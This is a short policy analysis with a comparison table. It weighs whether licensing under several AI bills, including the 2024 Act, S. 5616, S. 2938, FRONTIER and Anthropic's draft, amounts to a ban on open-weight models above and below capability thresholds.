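A narrow bill leaves developers free to publish open-weight models that fall below its threshold, so the claim that licensing is a ban is false for those models. Above the threshold, whether licensing amounts to a ban depends on the conditions for release.

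| Text | Below the line | Above the line | Change that would alter the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Act | Answered, but outdated benchmarks put many ordinary models above the line | Survives | Judge open weights by measured danger, exempt downloaders and retire the old benchmarks |
| Responsible AI Act | Answered | Survives if "enough safeguards" means control over copies | Let auditors approve a model that lacks dangerous abilities |
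| S. 5616 | Answered | Reduced, because officials can ban a model only over five kinds of risk | Compare each model with open weights already available |
| S. 2938 | Answered | Answered, if a developer only has to enroll in testing | Add a pass mark that requires control |
| FRONTIER (July text) and Anthropic's draft | Answered | Answered, because developers may publish unless the government shows an imminent catastrophe | Require control over copies before release |

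FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft answer the objection but give up some safety, because an order under either would come too late for weights that were already public.
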